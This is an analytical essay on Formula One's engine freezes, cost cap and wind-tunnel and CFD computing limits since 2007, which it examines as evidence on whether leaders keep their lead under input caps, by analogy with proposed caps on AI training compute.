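# Engine freezes and budget caps in Formula One as evidence on whether leaders keep their lead when inputs are limited

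## How Formula One works and what its limits restrict

Formula One is an international motor-racing championship, dating from 1950, in which every team builds its own cars. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) writes and enforces the rules. Since 2007, it has at various times frozen engine designs, rationed the changes that engine makers could make, capped what teams spend, and limited their time in wind tunnels and on simulation computers. These rules provide evidence on whether leaders stay ahead or rivals catch up when everyone's inputs are limited. The same question comes up in AI policy, where one proposal is to cap the computing that developers may use to train a model. It is unclear whether such a cap would protect the companies now in front.

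### Teams, engines and points

Eleven teams race in 2026, up from ten in 2025, and each enters two cars. According to McLaren's beginner's guide, *F101* (2026), the winner of a race scores 25 points, second place 18, third 15, and so on down to one point for tenth. Both cars' points count towards the team's total, and the team with the most points over the season wins the Constructors' Championship. Drivers compete for a separate title, but the constructors' title is more useful for studying whether leaders keep their lead, because the limits apply to teams and engine makers.

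Since 2014 the Formula One engine has been a "power unit", a turbocharged combustion engine plus an electrical system that recovers energy and feeds it back to the wheels. Most teams do not make their own, and five makers supply the whole field in 2026. Autosport's *Which engine will each F1 team use in 2026?* lists four teams with Mercedes engines, three with Ferrari, two with Red Bull Ford, and one each with Honda and Audi. A works team is one that an engine maker runs or partners with, while a customer team simply buys its engines. An engine maker can lead even when its own team does not. McLaren, a Mercedes customer, won the constructors' title in 2024 and 2025, beating the Mercedes works team with the same make of engine.

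Lap time depends mainly on the engine, the aerodynamics, the tyres and the driver. Air flowing over the bodywork presses the car onto the road. This downforce lets the car corner faster but adds some drag, which slows it on the straights. Aston Martin, one of the eleven teams, calls aerodynamics "the prime performance differentiator". Pirelli supplies all the tyres, so no team can buy better ones. A good car still gets more performance from them, and Honda's *2026 F1 Explained* describes maintaining tyre grip over time as one of the chassis's two main jobs.

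Formula One results seem to depend more on the team and its car than on the driver. Statisticians can separate the two effects because teammates drive nearly identical cars and drivers change teams. Using finishing orders from the 2014 to 2021 seasons, van Kesteren and Bergkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Formula One Race Results*, attributed about 88% of the variance in results to the constructor. They excluded cars that failed to finish, and Mercedes dominated most of those years, so the figure might partly reflect the period. But an earlier study they cite, which covered seasons before 2014, found 86% using a different method. Lindner, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of Success*, studied the same eight seasons as van Kesteren and Bergkamp, but added lap times from qualifying (the session that sets the starting order) and allowed driver and constructor ability to change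 from race to race. Drivers were generally steadier than constructors, and for many pairings the constructor contributed more. "Constructor" in this research covers the engine, bodywork, pit crew and strategists together. Still, if most of the result comes from what a team builds and how it operates, rules about building should matter a good deal.

### Four kinds of limit, and a handicap

The oldest and most familiar kind of rule is a limit on the product. The FIA's *Section C* (2026), the technical rules, fixes the size of the combustion engine at 1,600 cubic centimetres and caps the flow of fuel energy at 3,000 megajoules an hour, or about 833 kilowatts of chemical energy. This stops makers from winning by burning fuel faster but leaves other routes to speed open, such as wasting less of the fuel. Each extra percentage point of efficiency adds roughly 8 kilowatts at full flow. The limit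 can also change. *F1 agrees gradual engine rule changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the FIA, teams and engine makers have agreed to raise fuel flow by 5% in 2027.

Under a freeze, an engine maker submits its design to the FIA, which registers it (homologation), and the maker may then change only what the rules permit. Under the 2026 rules, the main assembly of the combustion engine has been locked since 1 March, according to PlanetF1's *Explained*, and only makers that qualify for extra upgrades may change it for the rest of a five-year cycle. A product limit such as the 1,600cc rule lets makers keep improving their engines as long as they comply, whereas under a freeze a maker that registers a poor engine has to keep racing it.

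The FIA's *Section D* (2026) sets the cost cap at $215 million per team for the 2026 season and lets each team decide how to divide the money, so one may spend more on aerodynamics and another on suspension. The cap's stated aims include competitive balance, sporting fairness and the teams' financial stability. Before 2021 there was no such limit, and richer teams could buy the best people and facilities (Barretto, 2026, *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*). Richer teams can still outspend others on drivers' pay, marketing and the salaries of their three best-paid other staff, because the cap excludes these.

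Quotas on testing and computing also limit how many experiments teams can run. Teams try out new bodywork in wind tunnels and in computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the computer simulation of air flowing over a car. The FIA's *Section F* (2026) divides the year into six periods of roughly eight weeks and sets a baseline for each: 320 wind-tunnel runs, 80 hours with the wind blowing, 2,000 new shapes for simulation, and six million units of computing. One unit is a processor core running for an hour at one gigahertz, so the baseline is enough to run about 1,500 cores at three gigahertz, day and night, for eight weeks. A team with more money cannot buy more runs or core-hours for this work and can only choose better shapes to test.

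Few teams receive the baseline, because the FIA adds a handicap based on championship position. The reigning champion gets 70% of the baseline, second place gets 75%, and so on in steps of five points, up to 115% for a new team or one in tenth place or lower. The champion therefore gets 224 wind-tunnel runs and the teams at the back get 368, about 64% more. The FIA resets the percentages halfway through the year using the current standings. The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* gives the example of Haas, which slipped from sixth in the middle of 2025 to eighth at the end, and so began 2026 with 32 more runs and 200 more simulated shapes per period than it had in the second half of 2025.

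The rules also help engine makers that fall behind. One whose combustion engine measures at least 2% behind the best gets an extra upgrade to its frozen design, and one at least 4% behind gets two, along with some relief from the engine makers' own spending cap. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's single-seater director, says in the FIA's *Power Ups* (2026) that this is "not a kind of balance of performance mechanism". A maker that is behind gets more room to develop but must still find the improvement itself, and nobody gets a higher fuel flow or a lighter car on race day.

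The handicap serves the sport's purposes but makes the results harder to use as evidence. The quota gives the last team 64% more testing than the first, so if the gaps between teams shrink, the results alone can't show whether the cause was the limit itself or the extra testing given to lower-placed teams. A limit that is the same for every team is a cleaner test of whether leaders keep their lead when inputs are limited.

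A freeze, a spending cap and a quota on experiments could each plausibly preserve the leaders' advantage or reduce it, which is why the record is worth examining. A freeze stops the leader from pulling further away in the frozen part, but it also stops everyone else from catching up there, so they have to look for speed elsewhere. A spending cap constrains only teams that would otherwise have spent more. If those are the leading teams, the cap should help their rivals, but the leaders keep the buildings, tools and know-how they paid for earlier. A quota gives each team the same number of experiments, but some teams are better at choosing which ones to run.

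### What counts as catching up

People who say that a rule "closed up the field" may mean any of three things. The spread may have narrowed, so that the gap in lap time between the fastest and slowest cars is smaller. The order may have changed, so that a different team wins. Or newcomers may have succeeded, whether as teams or as engine makers. Each can happen without the others. Here is an invented championship with three teams, each running one car, and for simplicity no crashes, breakdowns or luck:

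| Season | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D (new) | Spread | Winner of every race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 90.0 s | 90.6 s | 91.2 s | – | 1.2 s | A |
| Spread narrows | 90.0 s | 90.3 s | 90.6 s | – | 0.6 s | A |
| Order changes | 90.6 s | 90.0 s | 91.2 s | – | 1.2 s | B |
| Newcomer succeeds | 90.0 s | 90.6 s | 91.2 s | 90.3 s | 1.2 s | A |

In the second row the spread has halved, but over 24 races Team A still scores 600 points, Team B 432 and Team C 360. A newspaper could truthfully report the closest field in years even though the championship had not changed. The spread can also mislead when only the slowest team improves. If Team C goes from 91.2 to 90.6 seconds and Team B stays where it was, the spread halves, but Team A's margin over its closest rival is still 0.6 seconds.

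Luck affects races, so a narrower spread has some value to the teams behind. Over a 55-lap race, a gap of 0.6 seconds a lap adds up to 33 seconds, and a gap of 0.3 seconds to about 16. A slow tyre change or a small mistake is more likely to lose the leader 16 seconds than 33. Narrowing therefore makes upsets more likely, and if it continues, the order may change. But narrowing is not itself a change of order, and whether it matters to the leader depends on how often it leads to one.

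A new team's results need careful interpretation because a newcomer can buy part of what it lacks. Cadillac, the new team of 2026, races with Ferrari engines until engines from its owner, General Motors, are ready for 2029, so its success would show that a new team can build a competitive car around another company's engine. Audi took over an existing team but arrived with its own engine, so its success would show that a new engine maker had matched the established ones at the hardest part of the job. The period measured also matters, since a team can win every race of one season and none of the next. *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) reviews statistical work that treats balance within a race, within a season and between seasons separately.

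### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. A cap on training compute would not hold capability still, because developers keep finding better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this algorithmic progress as either a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability or a rise in the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. One of its examples is OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Estimates of the yearly fall range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that a cap meant to keep dangerous models out of reach would have to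 fall over time. At the low end of that range, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP this year would take about 3 × 10²⁴ next year; at the high end, it would take less than 2 × 10²³. The gains may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single design change, the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, which today's language models use. Whether leaders keep their lead under a cap would largely depend on who makes such discoveries and how quickly others copy them. There is no long record of AI developers competing under a common cap, but Formula One has a long record of teams competing under its own limits. The FIA publishes the rules, and the public database that Petróczy and Csató use contains the starting and finishing positions for all 1,125 races from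 1950 to 2024, so anyone can compare the order before a limit with the order after it.

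## The engine freeze of 2007 to 2013

In 2006 Formula One replaced its 3-litre V10 engines with 2.4-litre V8s, and the FIA froze the design of the new engines before the 2007 season began. This was the sport's first engine freeze, and it lasted until Formula One stopped using V8s at the end of 2013.

### The rule

The V8 rules gave engineers little room even before the freeze. They fixed the angle between the two banks of cylinders at 90 degrees, capped the cylinder bore at 98 millimetres, set a minimum weight of 95 kilograms and banned some exotic materials. Hughes writes in *Lessons from F1's last engine freeze* that the seven makers' engines were remarkably close in performance by the end of 2006. In October 2006, Scarborough's *Understanding the New Engine Rules* put the usual spread at 1 to 2%, or perhaps as little as 10 to 15 horsepower on engines producing over 750. Scarborough thought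 this rare parity made it a fair time for a freeze.

The freeze was mainly meant to limit spending. Max Mosley, then the FIA's president, said the top teams had together spent more than a billion euros on engines in 2006 and called this "clearly unsustainable", according to SAE International's *Spec Formula One?* (2007). Some makers had up to 300 people working on engines. They were gaining nearly 5% more power each year, worth almost three quarters of a second a lap, so a freeze would also slow the rise in speeds.

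The FIA's *2007 F1 Sporting Regulations* required each maker to hand over, in October 2006, an engine that had already completed two races. The maker could then modify a list of parts once, provided it sent the FIA the details by 15 December and delivered the modified engine by 1 March 2007. The list included the ports, combustion chambers, camshafts, valves and pistons, which largely determine how an engine breathes and burns its fuel. According to Autosport's *Engine makers and FIA agree on rules*, many makers had wanted to make such changes because the FIA was also introducing a rev limit of 19,000 rpm, and the fastest engines had been reaching 21,000. After 1 March the FIA could still admit a changed engine "in its absolute discretion", but only after consulting the other makers and judging that the engine could fairly race against the rest.

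The freeze did not at first cover the air intake, exhaust and auxiliary equipment, which Honda kept developing in 2007 (Honda, *RA807E*). In October 2007 the FIA announced that it would end such exceptions and impose a "total freeze" for ten years from 2008 (Pitpass, *World Motor Sport Council announcements*, 2007). Mosley said that December that the partly frozen engines were "really evenly matched" (Motor Authority, *FIA ratifies ten year F1 engine freeze*), though Renault had good reason by then to disagree.

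### How the gap widened

The spread between engines was already larger at the start of the 2007 season than it had been under open development a few months earlier, according to Hughes. This was partly because of what the makers did over the winter. Hughes wrote in *MPH* that Mercedes effectively built a brand new engine for the freeze, inspired by the powerful Cosworth, and employed many former Cosworth people. Renault, the constructors' champion of 2005 and 2006, was trying to cut spending and took the freeze literally.

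Enforcement may have been weak at this point too. In *The other F1 power struggle*, Dodgins reports that engineers at some rival makers said the FIA had compared the engines in use during 2007 with those it received in March, but had never checked whether the March engines were legitimate developments of the October ones. If they were right, a maker could have gone well beyond the permitted list of changes over the winter and then raced the result legally, though nobody proved that any maker did.

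The reliability exception widened the gap further. A stronger piston can make an engine last longer at the same power, or allow more power for the same life, so a manufacturer could request a change for reliability and use it to go faster. Manufacturers could also ask to fit a cheaper part. The FIA circulated each request, and the other teams could object before the FIA decided. Aldo Costa, Ferrari's technical director, called this "a very good process", but rivals had a reason not to object. In 2008 Auto123 quoted an unnamed engineer who said that nobody had complained about one leading team's request because they feared they might genuinely need the same modification later.

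Fernando Alonso won the 2006 title with Renault, drove a McLaren with a Mercedes engine in 2007, and returned to Renault in 2008, so he could compare the two teams. He said that McLaren had gained some horsepower from a small step every three or four races, while Renault had more or less stopped developing. Alonso was speaking for a team that wanted help, but Autosport's *Rivals dismiss Renault's engine suspicions* also quotes Toyota's Pascal Vasselon as saying that Toyota had taken the same strict approach. BMW's Mario Theissen admitted to some gains but said they had come from parts outside the freeze, such as exhausts, air inlets, oil and fuel.

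Dodgins reported that by August 2008, one team's measurements put Renault's engine as much as 30 horsepower behind Ferrari's. Assuming a total of 750 horsepower, that is a 4% gap, at least double the spread at the time of the freeze. Theissen doubted the measurements and expected all the engines to be within 20 horsepower of each other, or about 2.7%.

Red Bull and its junior team, Toro Rosso, provided something close to a controlled comparison that year because they raced nearly identical cars with different engines, Renault in the Red Bulls and Ferrari in the Toro Rossos. Dodgins reports that in qualifying at Valencia, the Toro Rossos reached 287.1 and 285.0 km/h at one timing point, and the Red Bulls 281.1 and 280.9. Wing settings could account for some of the difference, but Toro Rosso also finished the season ahead of Red Bull.

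Before the freeze, 4% was less than a year's normal progress. Rivals would have kept improving too, but Renault could have tried to catch up by designing a better engine. Under the freeze, it had to ask permission to change its engine. Theissen said that if Renault had missed its chance in the first winter, "they cannot recover from it".

### Attempts to even out the engines

Renault got help at first. In October 2008 the FIA's World Motor Sport Council agreed that the teams could equalise engine performance for 2009, according to Pitpass' *World Motor Sport Council decisions* (2008). Two months later the teams agreed unanimously on a list of changes to the Renault, while every other engine stayed as it was. They made this correction without comparative testing, which they agreed was unnecessary, according to the FIA text in Autosport's *The full list of cost-cutting measures* (2008). The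 same package lowered the rev limit to 18,000 rpm and restricted each driver to eight race engines a season.

According to Hughes, people in the sport reckoned by the end of 2009 that Renault was still 30 to 50 horsepower behind despite its retune, and Mercedes had become the leading engine. Cars with Mercedes engines took six of the top seven places in qualifying at Monza that September.

On 21 September the FIA ruled that teams could remove any difference in power by reducing the more powerful engines, but that "no engine upgrades will be allowed", according to F1Technical's *FIA allows engine re-equalisation* (2009). Equalisation therefore depended on the makers of the stronger engines giving up power, and none did. Mercedes and Ferrari both wanted to return to the front in 2010, and *When some engines are more equal than others* estimated that 20 horsepower gained a car two tenths of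 a second a lap. The makers also didn't want to show rivals their performance figures.

Early in 2010 Renault again asked the FIA to equalise engine performance. The FIA declined because it saw too little evidence of a big difference in performance, according to Autosport's *Renault allowed to make engine changes*. It did approve changes that Renault requested on grounds of cost and reliability, the same exception that had helped Renault's rivals, but it rejected others that would have improved fuel consumption because those were purely for performance.

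Christian Horner, who ran Red Bull, said in Autosport's *Horner warns FIA over engine freeze* that "the problem with the engine freeze is that you freeze in an advantage." He argued that the engine would matter more as rival chassis became more alike, although the freeze was meant to make it matter less. He warned that without a correction, Mercedes-powered cars would win all the races and other manufacturers might leave.

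Adrian Newey, Red Bull's technical chief, told Dodgins in *Exploring F1's power games* that Mercedes had "systematically" blocked any retuning of the Renault engine through FOTA, the teams' association. Some people had argued that Red Bull should hand over its front wing in return for an engine upgrade, and Newey said he had heard this from a senior person at Mercedes. He replied that nobody was stopping Mercedes or McLaren from developing the same wing, whereas they were stopping Renault from developing an engine to match the Mercedes. His argument seems right to me, because a freeze lets the leader stay ahead by refusing rivals permission to develop, when it would otherwise have to keep improving.

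Mercedes had a case as well. A spokesman said that everything its engineers did conformed to the rules and that the FIA knew of it, as AutoRacing1's *Mercedes denies cheating* reports. Renault had the same winter to modify its engine and the same right to make requests afterwards. Comparing the engines on power alone also overlooks the Renault V8's fuel economy. Formula One banned refuelling for 2010, so an engine that used more fuel made the car heavier at the start. Cars with Renault engines started races about 10 kilograms lighter than the Ferraris, an advantage that Williams' technical director put at nearly ten seconds over the race in Bahrain, according to AutoRacing1's *Mercedes saying no to engine equalization*. That is about 0.2 seconds a lap over 49 laps.

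The size of the deficit remained uncertain because nobody ran all the engines on the same test bench. The makers had agreed on a way to compare them, Horner said in Autosport's *Red Bull pushes for engine equalisation*, but some teams stopped it from happening. Most of the available estimates come from people with an interest in the answer:

| Date | Estimate by | What it compares | Horsepower | Share of 750 hp |
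|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Scarborough | Spread between makers | 10–15 | 1.3–2% |
| August 2008 | A rival team | Renault with the best | Up to 30 | Up to 4% |
| August 2008 | Theissen | Spread between makers | 20 or less | 2.7% or less |
| Late 2009 | Hughes, reporting opinion in the sport | Renault with the best | 30–50 | 4–6.7% |
| 2010 | Horner | Renault with Mercedes | 30–35 | 4–4.7% |
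| November 2010 | Newey | Renault with Mercedes | At least 30 | At least 4% |

Newey gave only the percentage, and the horsepower figure is calculated from it. Horner called his 30 to 35 horsepower "about three per cent", but 3% of 750 horsepower is only about 22. Even so, nothing in these figures suggests that the first four years of the freeze brought the engines closer in power.

### Who won

| Season | Constructors' champion | Engine |
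|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Ferrari | Ferrari |
| 2008 | Ferrari | Ferrari |
| 2009 | Brawn | Mercedes |
| 2010 | Red Bull | Renault |
| 2011 | Red Bull | Renault |
| 2012 | Red Bull | Renault |
| 2013 | Red Bull | Renault |

The 2007 constructors' title needs a caveat. McLaren's drivers scored more points than Ferrari's, but the FIA had excluded McLaren from the constructors' championship for possessing confidential Ferrari information.

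Horner's warning about 2010 proved wrong. Cars with Mercedes engines won five of that year's nineteen races, while his Red Bull team won nine. Red Bull also won the next three titles, with an engine that the team's leaders had described as clearly short of power.

Teams with the same engines had very different results. From 2010 to 2012 Red Bull won 28 races, while the Renault works team and its successor, Lotus, won one, according to Grand Prix Engines. McLaren won 18 with Mercedes engines, and the Mercedes works team won one. Newey estimated that a 4% power deficit slowed a car by "getting on for half a second a lap" at most circuits, but the differences between cars with the same engine were evidently large enough to outweigh that.

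### Competition moves to the air

Scarborough had predicted in 2006 that Formula One would become "effectively, a chassis formula", with aerodynamics the most important factor in lap times. A race in Abu Dhabi at the end of 2010 showed how far aerodynamics could make up for a less powerful engine. Alonso, by then at Ferrari, needed to pass Vitaly Petrov's Renault to win the drivers' title, but tried for over an hour and could not. Dodgins attributes the Renault's speed on the straights to its F-duct, which let the driver reduce drag by disrupting the airflow over the rear wing. Some people watching had thought the Renault engine must be powerful after all.

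The exhaust-blown diffuser let teams use the frozen engine's exhaust to gain downforce. A diffuser is the upswept rear section of a car's floor. It speeds up the air passing under the car, which lowers the pressure there and adds downforce. Red Bull's 2010 car had its exhausts low down, where the jet of gas helped to seal the edges of the diffuser and increase this effect. According to Autosport's *Banned*, the team hid this during testing by putting stickers of exhaust outlets in the old position.

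Exhaust flow falls when the driver lifts off the throttle on the way into a corner, just when the car needs grip. Red Bull and Renault solved this problem with engine maps, the software settings that control throttle, fuel and spark. In "cold blowing", the throttle stayed open while the software cut the fuel and spark, so the engine acted as an air pump. In "hot blowing", the software delayed the spark so fuel burned in the exhaust and produced a stronger jet. According to Beamer (2011), in *F1 technology 2011 part 2*, Renault estimated that its engines were using around 10% more fuel in a race than the year before as a result.

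None of this required a new piston or valve. Rivals soon copied the low exhausts, but Red Bull had a head start and had worked extensively with Renault on the engine maps. The engine maker's skill therefore still mattered, even though the company could no longer freely redesign the engine.

The FIA struggled to stop teams from using engine maps to produce downforce from the exhaust. It explained in Speedcafe's *Q&A* (2011) that it had assumed any aerodynamic benefit from an exhaust was incidental to producing torque, until it began to see maps whose main purpose was downforce. It tried to impose limits in May 2011 but postponed them because it could not easily separate the extreme maps from legitimate ones. In June it banned teams from changing maps between qualifying and the race, and at Silverstone in July it tried stricter limits. Renault argued that it needed different settings to protect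 its reliability record, and the FIA first allowed them, then reversed its decision overnight. The teams then agreed unanimously to return to the June rules for the rest of the season.

Ferrari won at Silverstone, its first victory of the year, but one race is too little to measure how much the stricter limits slowed Red Bull. For 2012 the FIA moved the exhaust outlets higher, away from the diffuser. Teams then shaped the bodywork to guide the gases back down to the floor, and Red Bull won the 2012 and 2013 titles.

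### Did the leaders keep their lead?

In 2006, the engines were nearly equal and Renault was champion. The makers that then gained an advantage were those that worked hardest on the permitted changes, first in the winter before the rules took full effect and then through reliability requests. The freeze preserved this new advantage by making them difficult to catch. In 2010, after three full seasons of frozen engines and a retune for Renault, Tim Routsis of Cosworth still put the field within about 4%, compared with Scarborough's estimate of 1 to 2% at the start.

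Hughes recalls that the engines eventually became so closely matched again that teams thought of them as plug-in components. That counts in favour of the freeze, but he gives no figures. The convergence also can't be credited to the freeze alone, because it came after the FIA had used its discretion several times to let weaker makers catch up, and makers may have run out of improvements to disguise as repairs.

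Rob White, Renault's deputy managing director for engines, thought a freeze hindered convergence. In Auto123's *From Renault Sport F1*, he said in 2013 that the engines were still "all very different" because the FIA had frozen them when the V8 was relatively immature, and that makers can arrive at common solutions more easily when development is open. This does not contradict Hughes, because different designs can produce similar power. The 2006 season supports White's argument, since seven makers came within a couple of per cent of one another in the V8's first year. But they had tight design rules and enormous budgets, and the weaker makers might not have kept up for another seven years.

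The order among teams changed during the freeze, though the freeze may not have been the main cause. Ferrari won the constructors' title in each of the first two frozen seasons. The change came in 2009, when the FIA rewrote the aerodynamic rules and slick tyres returned. Newey credited the new rules for Red Bull's rise. He said in Autosport's *Engine still a disadvantage, says Newey* that progress under the earlier, stable rules had depended on repeated refinement and resources. Red Bull had fewer resources than some of its rivals, he said, but the new rules gave it a chance to "out-think them".

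The freeze probably helped Red Bull by limiting how much time it lost to its weaker Renault engine. White estimated that without the freeze and the rev limit, Renault would have found another 75 horsepower by 2013, worth about 1.5 seconds a lap at Monza. A richer manufacturer might have gained more, leaving Red Bull with a larger deficit. Under the freeze, Red Bull had to make up less than half a second a lap through aerodynamics. All teams were free to develop their aerodynamics, but Red Bull's rivals could not catch it for four years.

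## Limits on wind-tunnel time and simulation computing since 2009

While Formula One's engines were frozen, teams competed on aerodynamics under limits they had set themselves. In 2009 they began rationing wind-tunnel time and computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The FIA took over these aerodynamic testing restrictions in 2014 and added the handicap in 2021. The restrictions are the sport's closest equivalent to a cap on AI training because they limit computing itself.

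### From a teams' agreement to an FIA rule

The cost cuts of December 2008 ended track testing during the season, except in practice at race weekends. According to Autosport, they also banned wind-tunnel models above 60% of full size and wind speeds above 50 metres a second from January 2009. The teams still had to agree on a formula for balancing tunnel work against CFD. Autosport's *FOTA agrees cost-cutting plan* reports that FOTA's members signed an agreement on aerodynamic testing that January. A team could trade tunnel time for CFD at a fixed rate up to an overall limit, and the teams planned to halve aerodynamic development for 2010, according to Autosport's *FOTA continues push to reduce costs*.

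By 2013 the agreement allowed 60 hours of wind a week or 40 teraflops of computational fluid dynamics (a teraflop is one trillion floating-point operations a second). Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014* reports that the FIA's own limits allowed only 30 hours or 30 teraflops. The FIA also limited teams to 80 tunnel runs a week. Teams had typically been doing more than 250, with the tunnel working day and night, so this cut of about two thirds was probably harsher than the cut in hours or teraflops.

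A team could choose any mixture of tunnel and CFD that satisfied this formula:

wind-on hours per week ≤ hours limit × (1 − CFD use ÷ CFD limit)

Under the 2014 limits, a team using 12 teraflops could run its tunnel for 30 × (1 − 12/30) = 18 hours a week. By 2017 the FIA had lowered both limits to 25, so the same 12 teraflops left 25 × (1 − 12/25) = 13 hours. In both cases, each teraflop used reduced tunnel time by one hour. Under the earlier agreement between the teams, the reduction was an hour and a half, assuming that trade-off was also linear. The FIA therefore allowed less testing overall, but teams gave up less tunnel time for each teraflop of CFD.

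The teraflop figure was an average over eight weeks. A team multiplied its number of processor cores by their clock speed, the seconds they ran, and the most floating-point operations a core could do in one clock cycle, then divided by the number of seconds in eight weeks. For example, 500 cores at 3 gigahertz, each capable of eight operations per cycle, have a peak speed of 500 × 3 billion × 8, or 12 trillion operations a second. Running them nonstop for eight weeks uses 12 teraflops of the allowance, and running them half the time uses six. Twelve teraflops over eight weeks is about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the FIA was in effect capping the total number of operations, much as a cap on training compute would.

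### Chips built to suit the limit

The formula counted all the operations that a chip could perform in theory, including those it never performed. CFD programs constantly need new data from memory, and cores do no arithmetic while they wait for it. Teams could therefore gain by using chips with less idle arithmetic capacity.

Before the FIA's limits came in, Rob Lewis explained in High Power Media's *CFD* how a team could get more useful computing within a limit on theoretical chip speed. Lewis estimated that most teams used around 20 teraflops. A six-core Intel chip of the time counted as 0.1224 teraflops, so a team could run 163 of them. Lewis then imagined a chip altered for Formula One that lost 25% of its theoretical speed but only 5% of its real speed on CFD. That chip would count as 0.0918 teraflops, so the team could run about 218 of them, which would do the work of about 207 of the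 originals. The team would get 27% more useful computing (0.95 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.27) and still comply with the limit.

Around 2012, the chip maker AMD built "Fangio", a version of its Opteron 6276 processor with reduced floating-point capacity. Simon Williams, the head of aerodynamic software at Mercedes, told AMD in a promotional interview that the chip "was pushing the boundaries of the regulations". Saw (2022), in *Mercedes and AMD share how working together helped them win*, adds that AMD made the chip for Ferrari, a team it sponsored, and limited each core to two operations per cycle. Saw writes that this let Ferrari do up to four times as much CFD as its rivals.

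A fourfold gain for Ferrari looks like an upper bound. If rivals' cores counted at six operations per cycle, as in Lewis's example, Ferrari could have run three times as many cores. A fourfold gain would require rivals' cores to count at eight and Ferrari's to lose no real speed. Whatever Ferrari gained, it wasn't enough to win the constructors' title, which Red Bull won in 2012 and 2013.

Lewis thought the limit had drawbacks. Teams bought very specific hardware and often discarded working machines to make room for it, so the rule didn't save money as intended. Carmakers outside the sport were moving to unsteady simulations, which follow the turbulent air behind a car as it changes, and using automatic optimisation, in which a computer repeatedly alters a shape to improve it. Both take a lot of computing, so most Formula One teams kept to older, time-averaged simulations and had engineers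 draw new parts by hand. As one would expect under such a limit, teams made their programs more efficient and searched old results for useful information, but the limit also discouraged them from learning methods that might have served them better.

Lewis suggested measuring hardware on standard CFD programs instead, but expected teams to find ways around that too. Other possibilities were to give every team a share of one central computer, or to cap spending and let teams look for the best value. By 2017 the FIA had made a smaller fix, which let teams exclude AVX, a set of instructions that lets a core do several operations at once, from the count if they made a declaration about it.

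### Counting core-hours

For 2021 the FIA ended the trade between tunnel and CFD, gave each its own limit and raised the computing allowance, according to Williams. Its present measure ignores operations per cycle altogether. Under the FIA's 2026 rules, a simulation's use of computing is

AUh = cores × seconds × GHz ÷ 3,600

where AUh stands for "allocation unit hours". A two-hour run on 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz uses 1,000 × 7,200 × 3 ÷ 3,600 = 6,000 AUh. The baseline of six million AUh is enough for 1,000 such runs in each testing period. A team that also simulates all 2,000 of its new shapes has an average of 3,000 AUh for each, or one hour on those 1,000 cores.

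Fangio, Lewis's altered chip, would not help under this formula because it would count the same as the original and do 5% less work. Teams now want the chip that completes the most CFD per clock cycle, which is how Williams described Mercedes's aim. Mercedes switched to new AMD processors at the start of 2020, with the 2021 rules in mind. Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices* reports a 20% improvement over the previous system, which was three and a half years old, when new chips usually brought 1 or 2%. These figures come from AMD and Mercedes, which carried AMD's logo. They also said the change had halved the time or workload, but computing that is 20% faster takes only about 17% less time. They may have meant that engineers could now try two designs a day rather than one.

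Because AUh depends on clock speed, a team could gain by slowing its processors when a program spends much of its time waiting for memory. Slowing the clock by a third would cut AUh by a third but reduce the program's real speed by less than a third. The FIA prevents this by rejecting any declared clock speed below the manufacturer's standard one. It also bars exclusive hardware, so a company could no longer build a chip for one team alone. A team must use processors of a single kind and may not run part of the calculation on another device.

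These rules currently do not allow graphics processors (GPUs), which also do most AI training. The FIA has promised to allow them from 1 January 2028, but its rules of June 2026 contain no formula for counting their use. The existing formula would overstate GPUs' computing power, because each GPU core does much less than a core in an ordinary processor. A hypothetical GPU with 10,000 small cores at 1.5 gigahertz would use 15,000 AUh an hour and exhaust the whole baseline in 400 hours. The FIA will need a conversion rate between the two kinds of chip, and if it gets the rate wrong, the teams that notice first will benefit.

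The limit on new shapes also needs detailed rules, because a team might otherwise get several results from one simulation. The bodywork must be symmetrical, which stops engineers from trying one design on the left of the car and another on the right. Two cars in one simulation count as two shapes. A simulation in water also counts, because it shows how air would flow over the real car. Teams can still change the ride height, steering or wing-flap angle without using up another shape. Contractors' work counts towards a team's total. Under the FIA's *2025 Formula 1 Sporting Regulations* (2024), teams also had to report aerodynamic staff who moved between teams and show that they had taken reasonable steps to avoid disclosing designs and data.

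The computing limit covers only the solver, the program that calculates the flow, so some useful work falls outside it. The FIA classes machine learning on simulation results as post-processing, so teams can apparently use unlimited computing for it. A team could, for example, train a model on its old simulations and use the model's predictions to decide which shapes to simulate next. Teams can also improve their simulation methods without using their allowance if they test them on a shape they simulated more than 30 months ago or one that the FIA supplies to everyone. Established teams have more old results to learn from, although the FIA's shared shape lets newcomers work on their methods too.

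Teams must report their testing within 14 days of the end of each period, and keep the surface geometry from every simulation for two years unless the FIA agrees that they can delete it sooner. The FIA also arranges independent inspections. A team that exceeds a limit has its later allowance cut by at least ten times the excess. In the FIA's example, a team that makes 325 tunnel runs when its limit is 320 gets 270 in the next period. By the same rule, a champion that used 4.3 million AUh against a limit of 4.2 million would get at most 3.2 million in the next period, so deliberate overuse makes little sense.

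### The handicap since 2021

When the teams approved the handicap on aerodynamic testing, RaceFans noted that three teams had won every race since the beginning of 2014. Formula One had also considered adding weight to successful cars and reversing the starting order, but RacingNews365 explains that weights might come loose and that even casual fans disliked reversed grids. By some estimates, aerodynamics accounted for half of the difference between cars, so a handicap on testing could matter without interfering in the race. Cooper (2021) reports in *Why F1's revolutionary success handicap could change the sport* that Ross Brawn, who ran the sport for its commercial owner, called the handicap "a gentle correction". When someone from Mercedes complained, Brawn asked him to imagine finishing second or third and wanting some help.

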